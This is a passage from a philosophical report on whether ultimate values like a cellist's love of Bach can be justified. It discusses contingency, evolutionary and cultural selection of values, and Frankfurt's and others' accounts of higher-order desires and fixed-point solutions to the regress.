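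If these arguments convince her anyway, she could become coherent by giving up any one of her preferences. Carlsmith points out that each choice would make her a different person, and the promise of a dollar gives her no reason to become one rather than another. It is even less help in deciding between Ruth and Daniel, whose preferences are already coherent.

People who think values can be justified only from within other values can still deny that Ruth's love of the suites is arbitrary. Many of her other values favour it over Daniel's comfort, and these are reasons *for her*. But people who hold this view cannot give a reason that favours her values as a whole over his. Some would say that asking for such a reason makes no sense, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the post office is further away without saying further than what. That seems right if reasons always depend on a standpoint,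 as Street thinks, but realists deny that they always do.

### Whether contingency should weaken a value

Other coherent systems of values may trouble Ruth more when she remembers that she might have held one of them if a neighbour had not left a cello with her parents.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen described a similar discovery in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). He had chosen Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, and at Oxford he came to accept that some sentences, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", are true purely because of what their words mean, while others depend on how the world is. Students at Harvard, where Quine taught, mostly rejected this distinction, and Cohen realised that he probably would have too if he had gone there. He could give arguments for his view, but Harvard students knew those arguments and were not persuaded. He thought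 the same worry applied to religious and political convictions, including his own belief in equality, since he had grown up in a communist family in Montreal.

Roger White (2010), in *You Just Believe That Because…*, doubted that facts about a belief's origins raise a special problem. Cohen already knew that many able philosophers disagreed with him. If their disagreement was a reason to be less confident, learning where they had studied may have given him little further reason.

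Katia Vavova (2018) argued in *Irrelevant Influences* that people should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think it mistaken. A man who learns that his beliefs about which mushrooms are safe came from a practical joker has such a reason, because practical jokers often lie. Learning only that he would have believed something else had he grown up elsewhere may not give him one.

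In earlier work on evolution, Vavova had applied this idea to the whole of morality. To show that our values are probably mistaken, a critic needs some idea of what correct values would be like. But if we have to set aside every value while we consider whether ours are mistaken, we have no such idea, and so no reason to think that they are. Street would reply that we then have no independent reason to think they are correct either. Vavova answered, much as Enoch's defenders do, that if we needed an independent reason, we could not trust perception or reasoning either.

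Constructivists like Street hold that there is no truth outside Ruth's deepest values that they could fail to match, so her history could not show such a failure. But it could still count against a value by her own standards. If she found that she disliked her neighbours' accent only because her father had been a snob, she might well be ashamed of the feeling and try to get rid of it. She has no such objection to having come to the cello through a neighbour's generosity. In both cases, her other values determine whether the origin of a feeling counts against it. A general rule against contingent values would rule out nearly every value anyone has, probably including the values that made the rule attractive.

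Someone who expected her values to have an outside guarantee may conclude, more bleakly, that nothing matters. Kahane (2017), in *If Nothing Matters*, reconstructs the inference as follows: if nothing matters objectively, and to matter at all is to matter objectively, then nothing matters. He notes that few philosophers explicitly accept both premises, though each has powerful arguments behind it. Kahane also mentions an essay by the English philosopher R. M. Hare, in which a young Swiss guest of Hare's family read a novel by Camus and announced that nothing mattered. Hare persuaded him that to say something matters is to express concern about it, and that he was concerned about many things. This would satisfy Blackburn, but the guest may have wanted to know whether anything was *worth* his concern.

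Thomas Nagel took that worry more seriously in *The Absurd* (1971), although he thought most of the usual reasons for it were bad. One is that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. Nagel replied that, by the same reasoning, it does not matter now that nothing we do now will matter then. He also rejected the argument that life is pointless because chains of reasons have to end, since nobody needs a further justification for taking aspirin for a headache or keeping a child's hand off a hot stove.

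Nagel thought life was absurd because people cannot help taking it seriously, yet can always step back and see that what they take seriously is open to doubt. Ruth can watch herself repeat the same four bars of music as she might watch an ant climb a heap of sand. She then sees that she could defend her whole way of living only by relying on responses that are part of it. She can see this without finding that her life falls short of some higher standard, and when she stops watching herself, she will care about the four bars as much as before.

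Blackburn could reply that Ruth has learned nothing about her values by stepping back, since she has only briefly stopped being moved by them. But Nagel did not claim that she had found them mistaken. He compared her to someone who cannot refute a sceptic about the external world and goes on believing in tables, though with a little less complacency. He thought neither despair nor defiance was appropriate, because if nothing matters, then that does not matter either. He recommended irony instead, which is easier to adopt towards practising the cello than towards rescuing a drowning child.

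## How far evolution and survival narrow the range of values

Street thought Gibbard's cruel Caligula would hardly resemble a real human being. Evolution may partly explain this, since a family of people like him would probably not survive long. This is compatible with Premise 3, according to which the remaining range of values is still broad enough to include both Ruth's love of the suites and Daniel's love of comfort. Critics of the premise think evolution and social life exclude far more.

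Natural selection happens when people with some inherited trait leave more descendants than people without it. A woman's values can affect how many descendants she leaves only through what she does. Suppose three mothers look after their babies equally well. One loves her baby, another thinks she owes it to her ancestors to continue the family, and the third wants her neighbours to admire her. As long as they act alike, their babies are equally likely to survive, and selection cannot make any of the three values rarer. That could change if their behaviour differed, as it might if the third mother took less care of her baby when the neighbours were away.

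Economists who model the evolution of preferences build this limit into their definitions. In *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2018) ask whether a few newcomers with unusual preferences could do better than everyone else. They call a newcomer behaviourally distinct if, when everyone else follows one of the established population's stable patterns, she never makes a choice that an established member could rationally have made. Several of their main results apply only to newcomers of this kind.

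One of their games shows why. Two traders each gain 2 if they meet at the northern market, 1 if they meet at the southern market, and nothing if they miss each other. A newcomer likes meeting in the north twice as much as her profits there warrant. If everybody already goes north, she does too and gains 2 like the rest, so her preference neither spreads nor dies out.

### Darwin's bees

Darwin used hive bees to show how much a different way of life might change people's values. Worker bees kill the drones, which are their brothers, and queens kill rival queens. In *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*, Lillehammer quotes Darwin's remark that if people grew up under the same conditions as these bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

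The Victorian writer Frances Cobbe thought this would be a deadly blow to ethics. If conscience came from such a process, she wrote, it would be a provincial prejudice that better-informed people on Mars might smile at. Darwin answered that the bees had acquired their instincts for the good of their community. He used a similar standard for human morality, the general good, which he defined as raising as many individuals as possible in full health and vigour.

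The philosopher Henry Sidgwick was sure that a superior bee "would aspire to a milder solution of the population question". Darwin doubted it, because some human societies had limited their numbers by killing baby girls. As Lillehammer points out, this reply creates a problem for Darwin's answer to Cobbe. Darwin's own standard commits him to approving of infanticide in those communities unless he can show that it did not serve them.

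Darwin's bees are good evidence that creatures who can reflect on their values might have had values that horrify us. But the example changes almost everything about how people live and reproduce, so it does not show that people with human bodies and human children could live by the bees' morality for long. Someone can therefore accept the example and still think that selection leaves actual human beings very little room to differ in their values. To assess that view, we need some idea of how strongly selection acts on differences between people.

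### What a small cost does over many generations

Suppose that children always take their values from their parents, and that people who hold one value raise 1% fewer children than people who hold a rival value. Perhaps they pray for so long that they sometimes neglect the harvest. If $r_0$ is the number of people who hold the costly value divided by the number who hold its rival, and $s$ is the cost, the ratio after $t$ generations is

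$$r_t = r_0\,(1-s)^t$$

If people who hold one value have 1% fewer surviving offspring in each generation than people who hold another, the ratio of the first group to the second after 500 generations is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.0066, of what it was at the start. If the two groups began equal in size, there would be about one person in the first for every 150 in the second. At 25 years to a generation, this would take 12,500 years.

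A value that doesn't affect survival or reproduction has no such tendency to decline. Its share of the population changes only by chance, because some families happen to have more children than others. In a population of limited size, one of two such values will eventually disappear by chance if nothing else intervenes. The chance that a given value remains equals its starting share.

Luck can also save a costly value. Population geneticists treat selection as too weak to matter when the cost is well below

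$$\frac{1}{2N_e}$$

where $N_e$ is the effective population size, roughly the number of people who have children, adjusted for such things as unequal family sizes. The formula describes genes, of which each person carries two copies, so it is only a rough guide to values.

| Cost per generation | Fraction of the starting ratio left after 500 generations | Effective population for which this cost is at the threshold |
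|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0066 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 0.61 | 500 |
| 0.01% | 0.95 | 5,000 |

In an isolated community with an effective size of 50, even the 1% reduction in family size is only at the threshold. The threshold is much lower in a large population. Geneticists often estimate that the effective human population was about 10,000 for much of our evolution, which puts the threshold at 0.005%, or one child in 20,000. Almost any way of spending one's evenings affects family size more than that. Critics of premise 3 can fairly say that nearly all values carry some reproductive disadvantage.

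But a disadvantage above the threshold may still act too slowly to matter. At 0.01%, the ratio would take about 6,900 generations, or more than 170,000 years, to halve. No human way of life has stayed the same for nearly that long, and a value that slightly disadvantages its holders in one period may benefit them in the next.

Darwin observed in *The Descent of Man* that useless organs vary a great deal between individuals, and thought this was partly because natural selection no longer acts on them. The human appendix, for example, is sometimes large and sometimes missing. He also knew that it occasionally kills people, so an organ can persist even when it is useless and sometimes harmful. Ruth's love of difficult music might be like this, but music may also have helped people find partners or feel at home in a group, in which case the comparison fails.

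The calculation also assumed that children always copy their parents' values. If only one child in ten does so, and the rest pick up their values from adults in general, a 1% reproductive disadvantage has about the same effect as a 0.1% disadvantage would if every child copied their parents. After 500 generations, the ratio would be about 0.61 of its starting level instead of 0.0066. Monasteries have lasted for centuries by recruiting other people's sons, even though monks who keep their vows have no children.

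### Whether selection favours selfishness

Parents who help strangers at their own children's expense seem likely to leave fewer descendants, so one might expect selection to produce people who care only about their own material gain. Economists have tested this reasoning in models where people act on their preferences but their reproductive success depends on their material gain. For example, a person may help a neighbour out of affection, but that affection spreads only if people who feel it end up with more food or money than those who don't.

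In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) modeled people who meet at random in pairs. They found that the preferences that evolve depend heavily on whether people can tell what their partners want.

Suppose two farmers can each help with the other's harvest or stay at home. If both help, each gains 2, and if both stay at home, each gains 1. If only one helps, the helper gains nothing and the other gains 4. If both farmers care only about their own gains, both will stay at home, because each gains more by staying whatever the other does.

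Alger and Weibull describe newcomers who value mutual help at 7, although they gain only 2 from it materially. If farmers can see one another's preferences, the newcomers can help each other and stay at home when they meet anyone else. When they make up 1% of the population, they gain 1.01 on average, compared with 1 for their selfish neighbours, so their preference spreads.

If preferences are hidden, she does not know whether her partner will help. Helping is worthwhile for her only if the chance that he will help is more than a quarter. While people like her are rare, she therefore stays at home, as her selfish neighbours do. She gains as much as they do, so selection does not remove her preference. A village where people never help one another might contain many who would gladly help if they could trust their partners.

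Dekel and colleagues proved more generally that when people can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which means that no other shared way of behaving would give everyone more. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain materially by changing only her own behaviour, and any arrangement is stable if anyone who changed alone would definitely lose. Traders who cannot see each other's preferences could therefore go on meeting at the southern market for ever, although they would all gain twice as much in the north. But even a very small chance of seeing what a partner wants can destabilise such an inefficient arrangement.

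Real people are somewhere in between, since they blush, gossip and acquire reputations, but can also deceive each other. Even if everyone's preferences were visible, selection would not always favour kindness. In a model that Alger and Weibull take from Helmut Bester and Werner Güth, two people with visible preferences each choose how much effort $x$ and $y$ to make. The first person's material gain is

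$$\pi(x,y) = (b-x)x + cxy$$

where $b$ is positive and $c$, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how one person's effort affects the other's gain. Each person gives a weight of $\lambda$ to her own gain and $1-\lambda$ to her partner's. The stable weight is

$$\lambda^* = 1 - \frac{c}{2}$$

If $c$ is 0.5, each person's effort makes the other's more productive, and the stable weights are 0.75 on one's own gain and 0.25 on one's partner's. A generous person works harder than her own gain would justify, but her partner sees this and works harder too, which benefits her more than her extra effort sets her back. If $c$ is −0.5, each person's effort makes the other's less productive. The stable weight on the partner's gain is then −0.25, so selection favours people who will give up something to make their partners worse off.

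Selection can also keep different values in the same population. Suppose two people want the same piece of food and each can fight or give way. Two fighters lose 1 each, a fighter gains 4 against someone who gives way, and two people who give way gain 2 each. A bully who visibly loves fighting does well among people who care only about food, because they give way to her. But when bullies are common, they often fight each other and do badly. Alger and Weibull calculate that the two types do equally well when bullies make up ten thirteenths of the population.

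Selection favours pure material self-interest only if people's preferences are hidden and the population is so large and well mixed that people with the same rare preferences almost never meet. If families stay in the same area and people with the same unusual preferences often meet, selection favours people who care partly about what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Alger and Weibull call this a Kantian concern.

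These models show that self-interest has no general advantage, but they give premise 3 only limited support. They assume that material gains determine reproductive success, and most compare how much weight people give to their own gains and to other people's. They apply to a preference for Bach over comfort only if it changes what people gain. If it does, the models can predict which preference will spread, but the prediction may reverse in a different game.

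### Values as substitutes for natural selection

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) thinks selection has shaped human values much more closely. The paper mainly argues that current AI systems have no values of their own, but it begins with living things. An animal that could learn which berries were poisonous only by eating them would soon die. Evolution therefore produced mechanisms that act sooner than natural selection would, such as a bitter taste that makes the animal spit the berry out. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, Heylighen calls these mechanisms vicarious selectors. He thinks human feelings, beliefs and social norms are later additions to the same system.

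Such mechanisms can mislead, since some poisonous fruit tastes sweet. But Heylighen argues that natural selection eliminates organisms that systematically make the same mistake, and that evolution has gradually refined the mechanisms. If he is right, values that regularly lead people away from survival and reproduction should be rare.

Contraception is an obvious difficulty for Heylighen's account. Desires for sex and closeness used to lead fairly reliably to children, but millions of people now satisfy these desires without having any. By the standard of reproduction this is a systematic mistake, and selection has not had time to correct it. Heylighen could reply that selection will correct it, but then his account identifies the values that suited our ancestors, not the ones people can live by now.

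Heylighen's account also leaves room for people's values to differ. In his account, the mechanisms work on different problems and over different lengths of time, and they don't add up to a single score. When they conflict, people have to settle the conflict by thinking about it. Ruth and Daniel could have inherited the same liking for rest and for mastering difficult things, but settled the conflict between those likings differently. Heylighen supports his account with theory and familiar examples, not with new data on what people value.

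In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue that adaptation is more than maximising fitness. Organisms often need only to be good enough to survive and reproduce, and many very different ones are. Grass and grasshoppers both thrive, and it makes no sense to ask which has the better solution. They accept that selection also favours better solutions among organisms that live in the same way, as the 1% example illustrates, but they think evolution also produces new ways of living, often because organisms do better by avoiding competition. Similarly, a town with room for cellists, bakers and nurses may support people with quite different ends.

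### Values that people share across cultures

Many evolutionary theorists think morality spread among small groups of hunter-gatherers because it helped them coordinate and avoid harmful conflicts, according to Buchanan and Powell (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Morality and Evolutionary Biology*). If so, we would expect people everywhere to approve of much the same kinds of cooperation.

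The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry, with Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse, tested this prediction in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They searched ethnographers' descriptions of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired a man for stealing openly, because it showed he was not afraid of anyone.

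This agreement is impressive, but the study could not have detected every kind of disagreement. The researchers looked for seven behaviours that their theory predicted people would approve of, so they did not measure how much societies differ about sex, food or the gods. Two societies that praise bravery and respect for property can still disagree about who deserves protection or which duty comes first. People may also value returning favours partly as a means to living together peacefully, and so could agree about it without sharing their ultimate ends.

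In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared how people rated the importance of ten kinds of values as guiding principles in their lives. They used broadly representative samples from 13 countries, schoolteachers from 56 and college students from 54. On average, people nearly everywhere put kindness to those close to them, independence, and concern for all people and nature near the top, and power, tradition and excitement near the bottom.

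Two countries can have the same average ranking of values even if the people in each of them differ enormously. Agreement between countries also doesn't show that selection produced it, because people in different places face many of the same problems and may have worked out similar answers or learned them from each other. The evidence makes it hard to believe that human values could be just anything, but it gives much less support to the claim that survival forced people to rank them in one particular order.

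### Cultural drift

If people learn many of their values from their community, communities may compete with each other, as individuals do. A village whose customs cause feuds may break up, while a neighbouring village with better customs grows and attracts imitators. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) that this kind of selection has become much weaker.

Hanson thinks cultural selection used to work because there were many small, poor cultures, and famine, disease and war often destroyed those with harmful customs. Over the last few centuries, these cultures have merged into a few large ones, whose wealth and medicine protect them from the results of their mistakes. Their circumstances and norms also change faster. Firms still compete hard over technology and methods, because one firm can adopt a new machine without waiting for the rest, but a couple cannot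 change on their own what their whole society admires. Hanson concludes that shared norms are now drifting, often in harmful directions. The clearest sign, he thinks, is that birth rates are too low to maintain the population. He expects small, separate groups with large families, such as the Amish, to become much more important if this continues.

If Hanson is right, survival now restricts shared values less than it once did, at least for a while. But selection between communities may never have been strong enough to keep their norms adaptive. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) used records from New Guinea to estimate that groups there died out or broke up at rates of about 2% to 31% per generation. They calculated that a single custom that benefited groups would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to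 spread in this way. A process that slow could hardly have kept up with many changes at once. Communities can also copy a successful neighbour without any group dying out, and large modern societies contain many subcultures to copy from.

Low birth rates show that some current norms would eventually disappear if children always kept their parents' values, but many children of strict religious families leave the faith. Low birth rates also don't show that these norms are bad. A woman who has one child because she wants to be a surgeon might accept all of Hanson's claims about the future population and still think she chose well.

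### Survival as a standard

Hanson's worry is hard to share unless one already cares whether a culture lasts. *Evaluating terminal values* argues that natural selection is the only objective way to judge ultimate values, if a weak one, because some values die out with the people who hold them. The essay admits that this judgement comes from a similar concern about survival, a feeling of not wanting to be invested in goals that will probably go extinct.

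Anyone can try to predict whether a value will disappear, but the claim that people should therefore give it up depends on valuing persistence. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members gave up sex, dwindled from several thousand to a handful. Their decline shows that celibacy is a poor way to maintain a sect without enough converts, as many Shakers must have known, but not that they were wrong to think a celibate life worth living. Similarly, a people who exterminated their neighbours might flourish for a thousand years, but this would not show that extermination was right.

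Lillehammer reports that Sidgwick rejected a Victorian view that the ultimate good is to exist with the promise of future existence. He thought it could not be reconciled with common sense. He also pointed out that if evolution produced all the moral principles people have ever held, we cannot tell the true ones from the false by asking whether evolution produced them. He did not conclude that they are all doubtful, because he saw no more reason to distrust moral beliefs on this ground than other beliefs. Street later took the sceptical side, using natural selection's influence on moral beliefs as an argument against moral realism.

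The same point limits what critics of premise 3 could achieve. Suppose they proved that only people who love comfort can survive in the long run. Comfort, Daniel's end, would then have no lasting rivals, but the proof would not give Daniel a reason to think it better than Ruth's end. Removing every alternative to a value gives no reason to favour it, unless surviving is what makes a value good. Someone could hold that it is, but that is another claim about value, and we cannot use survival to test it without assuming it is true.

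Which values survive also depends on the environment. A reply to the essay compares values to fur, which is better white in the tundra and brown in the jungle, and adds that people change their environment a great deal, partly by changing one another. If a government came to power that killed musicians, Ruth would have good reason to hide her cello, and in a few generations there might be hardly anyone left who loved Bach. If the values most likely to survive were the best ones, killing musicians would make Bach's cello suites less worth playing.

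## Whether preferences about preferences can end the regress

Ruth's end and Daniel's are both compatible with survival, so Ruth needs some other support for hers. She has a meta-preference for it, since she wants to be a person who wants to play the suites well. But according to premise 4, this second want needs support as much as the first, and so would a third.

Anyone who wants to end this regress with a meta-preference has to show both that the series stops and that it stops somewhere non-arbitrary. A series can stop for reasons that don't justify its last step, as when a child stops asking her father "why?" because it is bedtime, whether or not his last answer was good.

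### Frankfurt's unwilling addict

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of preferences about preferences in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Watson, *Free Will*, 1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat or leave town. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt imagined a physician who wants to crave a drug so that he can understand the addicts he treats, but who has no wish to take it and may even make sure that he can't.

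More often, a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. Frankfurt called this a second-order volition and illustrated it with two addicts who always give in to their craving. The first, the unwilling addict, hates his addiction and tries everything to overcome it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants to act on the desire to refrain. Frankfurt thought that he thereby identifies himself with that desire, which is why he can meaningfully say that he takes the drug against his will. The second addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may have the same two first-order desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. He may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants his craving to move him.

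Frankfurt wanted to explain what it is to be a person with free will, not what makes an end worth having. He described a third addict who is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. On Frankfurt's account, the addict takes the drug of his own free will because he has the desire he wants to have. Frankfurt also allowed that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, on any basis or none. A meta-preference may therefore make Ruth's love of the cello fully her own, as the addict's love of the drug is his, without giving her a reason for it.

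Frankfurt also noticed that second-order desires can conflict, and that a person can then form a third-order desire about which of them to have. He saw no theoretical limit to this series, and thought that only "common sense and, perhaps, a saving fatigue" stop people from continuing it. But he thought a person could stop without stopping arbitrarily. Suppose a man wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. Frankfurt wrote that such a commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If someone asks the man whether he wants to have this second-order desire, he can answer that the question does not arise. Frankfurt thought it mattered little whether we say that the man implicitly has endless confirming desires or that his commitment has made the higher-order questions pointless.

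### Watson's objection

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson asked why someone could not also be a wanton about his second-order desires, with no preference about which of them wins. The unwilling addict has a craving, a desire to refrain, and a desire that the second should win. Watson saw no reason why the last, which is also just a desire, should have special authority over the others. Ruth might want her love of practising to overcome her love of lying in bed, and also want to be the kind of person who can enjoy a lazy Sunday. She then has four desires instead of two, and she could form a third-order desire in favour of either second-order one.

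Watson thought a "decisive commitment" does not help if it means only refusing to go to a higher order of desire, which he called "arbitrary". In his introduction to the 1982 volume, he wrote that the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people to be content, might satisfy Frankfurt's account perfectly. Richard Holton makes a similar point in his lecture notes *Free Will XII* with a hypnotist who implants a second-order desire in someone. Requiring a third-order desire would not protect the victim, since the hypnotist could implant that too.

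An implanted desire might still be a good one, but these examples make it hard to believe that a desire gains authority by being about another desire.

Watson instead distinguished valuing from desiring. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath without valuing the baby's death at all. The urge doesn't give her even a weak reason to drown the baby that her love then outweighs. Watson suggested that a person's values are the principles and ends she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make for a good and defensible life.

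He also thought Frankfurt had the order of reasoning wrong. People usually ask what is most worth doing, not which of their desires to act on. When Ruth considered the job, she thought about the music and the longer journey. Once she had concluded that practising was worth more than the salary, she wanted her desire to practise to win. Her meta-preference followed from that judgement, so it could not support the judgement.

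Watson seems right about how people usually deliberate, and this makes meta-preferences much less promising as support for values. If Ruth wants to love music because she thinks it worth the effort, she still has to say why it is. Watson did not offer an independent test of such judgements. He thought that a person can reject some of her values only by relying on others, which brings back the view that values are justified only by other values.

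### Stopping as one stops checking a sum

Frankfurt replied in a later paper, *Identification and Wholeheartedness*. He admitted that his earlier remarks about commitment were "terribly obscure" but still denied that the stopping point was arbitrary (recounted in Bas Peeters, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, 2016). He compared it to arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures could keep checking the sum forever, but it is sensible to stop if her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one. Frankfurt thought that a person could likewise stop reflecting on a desire when she has no conflict or doubt about it and expects none to appear.

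This is a good reply to the charge that people stop for no reason. But repeating a sum is useful because the total does not depend on what anyone thinks it is. Suppose Ruth gets one sum in twenty wrong, and a mistake the first time does not make one more likely the second time. She will get a sum wrong twice only once in 400 attempts, and will reach the same wrong total even less often, so if her two totals agree, they are probably right.

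When Ruth asks herself again whether she approves of her love of music, her answer probably comes from the same love. She is like the man Wittgenstein imagined, who bought several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports were true. A second yes shows that her attitude is steady, which is useful to know before she turns down a job, but it does not show that the attitude is right.

The comparison also fails when two people disagree. If two accountants reach different totals for the same column, at least one has made a mistake, and they can usually find it by going through the figures together. Ruth and Daniel could each reflect for years and correctly expect that more reflection wouldn't change their minds. That would give each of them a good reason to stop, but no reason to favour one end over the other.

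Holton points out that the comparison also fits inner conflict badly. The unwilling addict already knows that his desires conflict, so he is not waiting to see whether his answers agree. Frankfurt thought that such a person has to make a decision that makes one desire fully his own and leads him to regard the other as an outside force. But Holton notes that Frankfurt does not explain what this decision is in terms of desires. The decision, rather than the hierarchy, therefore seems to end the regress.

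Such a decision may also be a bad one. Peeters imagines a student who is jealous of a rival's high grade and also wants to congratulate him. The student sides with the kinder desire, perhaps only because he wants people to think him a good sport. He is still jealous, and the jealousy is still his even though he has disowned it. The philosopher David Velleman compared Frankfurt's advice to the behaviour of one of Freud's patients, known as the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. Velleman thought the man became ill from trying to disown his hatred, not from having mixed feelings.

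### Satisfaction

In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt suggested that a person identifies with a desire, without having to make a decision, when she is satisfied with it, meaning simply that she has no inclination to change her condition. Peeters quotes his explanation of why this avoids a regress. If satisfaction required Ruth to approve of her desire, someone could ask whether she was satisfied with her approval, then whether she was satisfied with that satisfaction. But on Frankfurt's definition, she need not believe, feel or do anything to be satisfied.

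According to *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), a person is satisfied with a higher-order desire if she has no aversion to it of a still higher order. A person can easily lack infinitely many aversions, though nobody could form infinitely many approvals. Ruth, for example, has no aversion to her fifth-order desires because she has never thought about them.

Satisfaction therefore stops the series, as Peeters accepts, but he thinks this conflicts with Frankfurt's view that being a person requires taking an active part in one's own motives. A person who is satisfied merely because she has no inclination to change seems close to the wanton, who does not care which motives she acts on. Frankfurt answered that the satisfied person's lack of resistance is not unthinking, but Peeters asks how it can involve reflection if she need not do anything. In a more troubling example from Velleman, a man has no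 inclination to change because he is too depressed to want anything else. Frankfurt's definition would count him as satisfied.

Even if Frankfurt could exclude the depressed man, satisfaction would not favour Ruth's end over Daniel's. She has no objection to her love of the suites, he has none to his love of comfort, and the willing addict has none to his craving. People may be entitled to keep any end they don't object to, in which case Ruth need not sell her cello just because she cannot prove that it is worth playing. But Daniel could keep his comfort on the same grounds, and neither of them would have a reason to prefer the end they already have.

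### Lewis on wanting to want

The American philosopher David Lewis also used second-order desires, but to define valuing. According to his *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis thought valuing was a particular kind of desire. An addict may want his high for its own sake and hate himself for wanting it. He does not value the high, and he wishes he wanted an ordinary, sober state of mind instead. Lewis concluded that to value something is to desire to desire it.

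This fits the addict but not Frankfurt's physician, who wants to want the drug but does not value it. Holton mentions a similar example by the philosopher Jeanette Kennett, in which someone wants to want strawberries because wanting them would be socially useful. A defender of Lewis can exclude both cases by counting only desires that a person wants to have for the sake of the desire itself. The physician wants the craving only to help his patients.

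If Lewis's definition is right, there is a good reason to stop at second-order desires. Wanting to want something is valuing it, so wanting to want to want it is only *wanting* to value it. Suppose Daniel wishes he longed to love difficult music, but he neither loves it nor longs to love it. It would be odd to say that he already values difficult music when he only wishes he did.

The definition can therefore stop at the second order without being arbitrary, but that doesn't end the series of justifications, which is what Ruth needs. A lawyer can explain what counts as a contract without giving anyone a reason to sign a particular one. Ruth and Daniel both value something in Lewis's sense, but they still have no reason to favour one end over the other. The ideal conditions are the only part of Lewis's theory that might decide between them, and people might value different things even under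 those conditions.

### Two value systems that share authority

Ruth's higher-level preferences may themselves conflict, and then she might hope that they lead to a compromise. The following example was invented for this report.

Suppose Ruth is torn between a value system that puts mastery first and one that puts comfort first. Each has a share of authority over her decisions, and the two shares add up to 1. To decide what the shares should be, she consults the two systems themselves. By the standards of the first, mastery should have 0.8 of the authority and comfort 0.2, because a cellist who never rests plays badly. By the standards of the second, mastery should have 0.3 and comfort 0.7, because complete idleness gets dull. She averages these two answers, giving each system's answer as much weight as that system's current share. She then does the same with the new shares, and so on up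 the levels. If $m_n$ is mastery's share at level $n$, then

$$m_{n+1} = 0.8\,m_n + 0.3\,(1-m_n) = 0.3 + 0.5\,m_n$$

| Level | Mastery's share if it starts with all the authority | Mastery's share if it starts with none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.525 |
| 10 | 0.6004 | 0.5994 |

The distance from 0.6 halves at each level, so every starting point leads to 0.6 for mastery and 0.4 for comfort. This seems to remove one source of arbitrariness. Ruth never reaches a last level, but after ten levels, another makes almost no difference.

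This depends on how much authority each system assigns to itself and to the other. If each assigns all of it to itself, any shares Ruth starts with will stay the same, whether they are 0.9 and 0.1 or the other way round. If each assigns all of it to the other, the shares swap at every level. For example, if mastery starts with all the authority, comfort has all of it at the next level and mastery has it back at the level after that. In this case, only an equal split would stay the same.

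Even when the shares do settle, Ruth can ask what gives the two rows, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), their authority. If the mastery system assigns a share $g$ to comfort, and the comfort system assigns a share $h$ to mastery, then, unless both are 0 or both are 1, mastery ends up with

$$\frac{h}{g+h}$$

With 0.2 and 0.3, mastery's final share is 0.6. If $g$ falls to 0.05, that share rises to about 0.86. If $g$ is 0, mastery eventually has all the authority, however little it had at the start. A fanatical set of values that cedes no authority would therefore displace any rival that cedes some, which is a reason to distrust the procedure.

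Ruth might answer that the rows describe how she thinks. But then the result also describes her, and a different pair of rows would describe Daniel. If she tries to justify her rows by a further standard for how much each system should concede, the regress starts again.

Averaging also needs a justification. Suppose Ruth instead followed whichever system had the larger share. If mastery began with 0.55, she would raise its share to the 0.8 it recommends and stay there. If mastery began with 0.45, she would lower its share to the 0.3 that comfort recommends and stay there. The starting point now decides the outcome, even though the two systems are the same in both cases.

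### Trammell's fixed points

Peeters considers whether people could accept an endless series of higher-order desires, as infinitists accept endless chains of reasons for beliefs. He thinks they would lose any sense of what they really want. That may well happen to someone who tries to work through the series one desire at a time. But mathematicians can often work out the limit of an endless series without going through every term.

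Philip Trammell's *Fixed-Point Solutions to the Regress Problem in Normative Uncertainty* (2021) addresses a related regress, which can arise when people do not know how they ought to choose. Suppose Ruth has to pick between a secure job and a risky one, and is unsure whether to aim for the best average result or to avoid the worst. She needs a rule for choosing when she is unsure about rules, but she may be unsure about that rule too, and about any further rule for settling that doubt.

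Trammell assumed that it makes sense to say *how much* more choiceworthy one act is than another given a person's uncertainty, not just which is more choiceworthy. He added further conditions that are too weak to pick out any particular theory of how to choose. Under these assumptions, the verdicts at higher and higher levels converge on a precise value for each act in any finite set. For example, two theories might assign the risky job values of 10 and 4. The theories at the next level might assign it 8.5 and 5.5, and those above them 7.75 and 6.25. If the gap keeps halving, the values approach 7.

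The title refers to values that another round of the same reasoning would not change, like the shares of 0.6 and 0.4 in Ruth's case. Trammell also showed that weaker conditions are enough if there are levels beyond all the finite ones. He thought the same kind of result holds for uncertainty about morality.

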